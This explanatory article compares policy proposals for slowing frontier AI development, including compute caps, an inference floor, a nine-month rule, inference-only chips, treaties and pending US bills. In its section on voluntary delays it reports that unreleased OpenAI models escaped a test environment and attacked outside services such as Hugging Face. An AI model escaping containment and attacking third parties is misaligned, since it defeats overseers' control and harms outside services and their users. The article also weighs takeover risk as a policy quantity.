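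The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it when, for example, researchers had spent years successfully solving AI alignment problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. They admit that the world would lose the benefits of better AI in the meantime, that America would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also admit that a government could abuse the powers involved, but they think a superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more.

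### The jump after a short pause

Calero objects that a short pause adds time at the wrong moment. Preparation is most useful in what Calero calls a critical window, when models are close to a dangerous ability but don't yet have it. Researchers can then experiment on models that are nearly dangerous, and AI can help them most. Suppose the window would open in two years and last for one year. A six-month pause today would delay its opening by six months, but it would still last no more than one year. A rule that halved the speed of progress throughout the window would make it last two years.

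The pause could even shorten the window. Chips and algorithms keep improving while developers wait, and the unused progress builds up. Calero calls this an overhang. Suppose a developer's computing capacity grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, and the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. Over six months, capacity doubles and better algorithms save a factor of 1.7. The developer's first training run after the pause can therefore use about 3.5 times as much effective computation as its last run before it, which is six months of progress in a single step. If that step falls inside the window, people have less time to prepare than they would have had without the pause.

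This calculation assumes that research continues at full speed during the pause. Some research would slow down, because researchers can only discover certain methods with very large models. Calero gives the example of reasoning, which would not have worked with a model the size of GPT-2. Calero also accepts that under a limit lasting several years, hardware would improve more slowly because demand for chips would be weaker. And a government could use even a badly timed six-month pause to hire inspectors.

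Calero thinks a full pause might be right if harm would arrive abruptly, if it would come without warning, or if preparing for it would take a very long time. Scher and colleagues think this is roughly the situation. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so governments should halt development well before that point. The choice between a halt and a slowdown depends largely on whether developers would recognize the danger before it arrived.

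Cheating on a long pause gets easier every year if computing capacity keeps growing, because this overhang lets a secret project catch up with the paused frontier sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem for Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040. A secret project that would have needed 24 months to catch up needs only 12 once its computing capacity has doubled. The other country then has half as long to notice and respond, so an agreement that was safe when signed may later become unsafe.

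### Limiting research compute

Calero would slow progress by limiting each company's R&D compute. Each company would have a hard cap on the FLOP it could use for R&D in a year, including failed experiments, and would pay a tax below the cap at a rate that rose with use. Suppose the cap is 100 units. The first 40 are untaxed, the next 30 are taxed at 25% of the chip rent, and the last 30 are taxed at 100%. A company that uses 90 units pays tax equal to the rent on 27.5 units. A separate limit on each training run, say 15 units, would stop the company from using its whole quota on one giant model.

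The government could let the cap rise at a chosen rate, which would release some of the overhang as it built up. It could also raise the cap for a company that showed it could manage faster progress safely. Companies could then get more compute for all their other work by doing safety research.

R&D compute is a good target for limits because companies use it to run the experiments that produce better algorithms, and only about a tenth of it goes to final training runs. But these algorithms take time to affect models, so most of the slowdown would come in the medium to long term. A cap on one company also wouldn't slow its competitors' published research, which that company could still use.

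Limits on AI research are harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs, because research consists of many small jobs. A regulator could roughly estimate a company's research compute by subtracting customers' inference from its total compute, but the company might label research as customer inference. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading labs. They could read the labs' messages, code and records of computer use, and watch researchers work. That would probably catch most cheating, but each country would have to let the other's inspectors see its most valuable secrets.

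### Reserving compute for customers

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. About a week later, AI Futures Project proposed an *inference floor*, which is the opposite of an inference cap. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and another 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. In an emergency, the government could raise the floor to 100%, which would amount to a pause.

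The developer in the previous section's example used 40 of its 100 units of capacity for R&D, or 55 under an inference cap. The floor would leave 5 for R&D. AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the developer's compute, for an effective total of 10 units. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would run at half the pace it had with 40 units.

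A floor set as a percentage weakens as the company grows. If the developer's capacity quadrupled in a year, 10% of it would be 40 units, as much as the developer had before the floor. The government would have to raise the minimums to prevent this, and AI Futures Project suggests adjusting them based on the models' measured capabilities.

The floor would benefit customers by lowering prices. Anthropic's external inference made up at most 34% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, so the company would have to roughly double what it served customers to meet the floor. With a price elasticity of 1.1, prices would need to fall by nearly half to attract that much extra use. Cheaper AI would help small businesses, but it would also speed up job losses and would not save electricity.

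Developers would look for ways to use the inference they run for customers to develop their own models. A developer could ask an outside company to generate training data with the developer's model, then buy that data from the company. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.

AI Futures Project modelled the floor as starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point fall between 2027 and 2030. In the model, the floor lengthens the time between that point and much stronger AI, but most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group considers this a defect because extra time is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and AI can help more with safety.

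An alternative rule that does better on this point would let developers use AI for research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. In AI Futures Project's model, this allows faster progress than the floor at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, cites evidence that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the newest model can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as a nine-month-old model can. If the length doubled every month, they would be 512 times as long. The rule therefore holds developers back little if AI research never speeds up sharply and a great deal if it does, which might make it acceptable to people who doubt that it will.

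The nine-month rule would also mean the public could use new models before the developer's own researchers could. But auditors would have to decide which of an agent's tasks counted as AI research. Fixing the payroll system clearly wouldn't count, but speeding up a database that researchers share with the sales team might.

AI Futures Project's ideal is a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the chance of a takeover would be

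1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%

That target is alarming, but in AI Futures Project's example the risk is 75% if development goes at full speed. A company could earn the right to move faster by using safer methods, which neither the floor nor the nine-month rule rewards. But the whole scheme depends on the assessors' judgement, and a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked.

### Chips that can't train

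In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips couldn't efficiently run the backward pass, the step in training that calculates how each parameter should change. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the researchers, describes a stronger version in which the manufacturer builds an approved model's parameters into the chip. Such chips exist, but new models soon make them obsolete, which a pause would prevent.

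Governments would also have to find the existing chips, register them and check that nobody used them for training until inference-only chips replaced them. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be hard to disguise. But if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a violator could train an equally good model after three years with about 3,700 of the same chips. The researchers accept that training efficiency would limit how long the pause could last.

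Inference-only chips might not prevent training. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), companies that design chips for inference don't usually try to make them bad at training. A skilled government could do the missing operations on other chips or approximate them. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues showed how to fine-tune a language model without a backward pass. Building the model's parameters into the chip would block this method, because nobody could change them. Ordinary inference-only chips might be good enough for domestic regulation, since companies are less capable than states and more likely to have whistleblowers.

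Users would go ten years without better models, though they could get more out of today's models with better prompts or longer computation. Mint acknowledges that the companies that own the approved models could become monopolists. But the pause should end more gently than a short one, because few training chips would be left and manufacturers would need time to build more.

### Restraining only the riskiest research

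The Institute for Progress would rather not slow AI in general. It proposes that the government first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. The government would encourage a company to move resources away from that research, as described in the previous section, only if the company crossed a threshold. AI progress under this policy might still be much faster than it is today. The institute warns that waiting until the danger was obvious could lead to crude laws, such as a ban on new data centres.

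When the institute wrote in August, the evidence that automated research was already speeding up progress was mixed. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models marked the start of a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no acceleration. The institute therefore recommends preparations that would be useful even if the danger never came, such as a bigger budget for the government's AI testing centre and a data centre that outsiders could fully inspect.

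This approach burdens users least, but its details are also the least settled. Nobody has set the thresholds, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure where the frontier is. If companies crossed a threshold before officials had agreed on how to measure it, the threshold would not restrain them.

### Growth and competition with China

Opponents of limits on development argue that delaying better AI would also delay economic growth and new medicines. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year. If an eighteen-month pause delayed treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 1.5 million more people would die. But someone who thought the pause would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.02 percentage points would expect it to save slightly more lives than that. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether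 the danger is real and whether a pause would reduce it.

A sudden halt could also hurt the wider economy. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that money is committed for years ahead. An inference floor would let companies earn something from the chips, whereas an inference cap would restrict the part of the business that pays for them.

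The argument from competition is that if America slows down, China will take the lead and the world will be no safer. AI Futures Project replies that China relies heavily on American work, because its companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms discovered in America. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped. If the lead is six months, China's own research moves at about half the American pace, so America could slow to half speed and keep its lead. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, in which case America would lose its lead in a year at half speed.

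Fithian says OpenAI has more AI hardware than all of China. That supports the more optimistic estimate for now, but China could build or buy more chips. AI Futures Project also argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead may give China better models to steal. If companies used a slowdown to improve security, it might lengthen the American lead.

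The competition argument is strong against a long American pause but much weaker against a moderate slowdown that the government could reverse. It hardly applies to an inference cap that exempts research, at least at first, although such a cap could send customers to Chinese models.

### Bills and voluntary delays in December 2026

Some companies have slowed development on their own. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. After Anthropic temporarily changed its own pace, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify instead of ad hoc decisions.

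On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But forecasters at AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so the security work may matter more than the delay itself. Such a short postponement is largely what Calero's argument would predict, since smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

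Congress has not passed a federal AI law. President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would also make developers report confidentially on the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, as Fist and colleagues explain.

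The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closer to limiting development. The news site Transformer reported in December that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, about as long as the whole period of dangerous progress in AI Futures Project's example.

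### The same tests for every limit

Limits on development address the dangers of stronger models but do little about job losses in the next few years. A ban on very large training runs is the easiest of these limits to verify, because such runs occupy enormous clusters for months. Rules about the content of research are the hardest to verify, because inspectors have to understand what researchers and their AI agents are doing.

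An inference cap would also let developers keep improving their models while it limited how much those models were used. If the government then lifted the cap, companies could quickly move chips from research to serving customers, and workers would face several years of improvements at once. The government could avoid this by raising the cap gradually.

Combining an inference cap with an inference floor would limit a developer's total compute. If a developer could use no more than 45 units of compute for customers, and that had to be at least 70% of its total, it could run only about 64 units. The combination would prevent the developer from moving chips to research, but customers would lose as much as under the cap alone.

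| Limit | Harms it mainly reaches | What users lose | Research that survives | Difficulty of verification | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference cap that exempts research | Electricity use; job losses if tight | Some of today's AI use | Developers' own research, which may speed up | Moderate | Use jumps, with stronger models |
| Six-month training pause | Danger from stronger models, briefly | New models for a few months | Everything except large training runs | Moderate | Developers catch up quickly |
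| Treaty with a 10²⁴ FLOP limit | Danger from stronger models | Better general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades | Narrow AI and permitted safety research | Very high | Large jump if hidden research continued |
| Cap and tax on R&D compute | Danger from stronger models | Better models arrive later | A limited amount of any kind | High | Smaller jump if the cap has risen gradually |
| Inference floor (70% customers, 25% safety) | Danger from stronger models | Little at first; prices may fall | Mostly published safety research | Moderate | Chips return to research at once |
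| Nine-month rule | Runaway automation of AI research | Little at first | Human research and work by older models | High | Newest models join research at once |
| Inference-only chips | Danger from stronger models | About ten years of better models | Declared research on remaining training chips | High until old chips are gone | Slow restart for lack of training chips |
| Moving resources from the riskiest research | Severe harm from automated AI research | Little | Everything below the thresholds | Unknown until someone sets the thresholds | Depends on what the safety work achieved |
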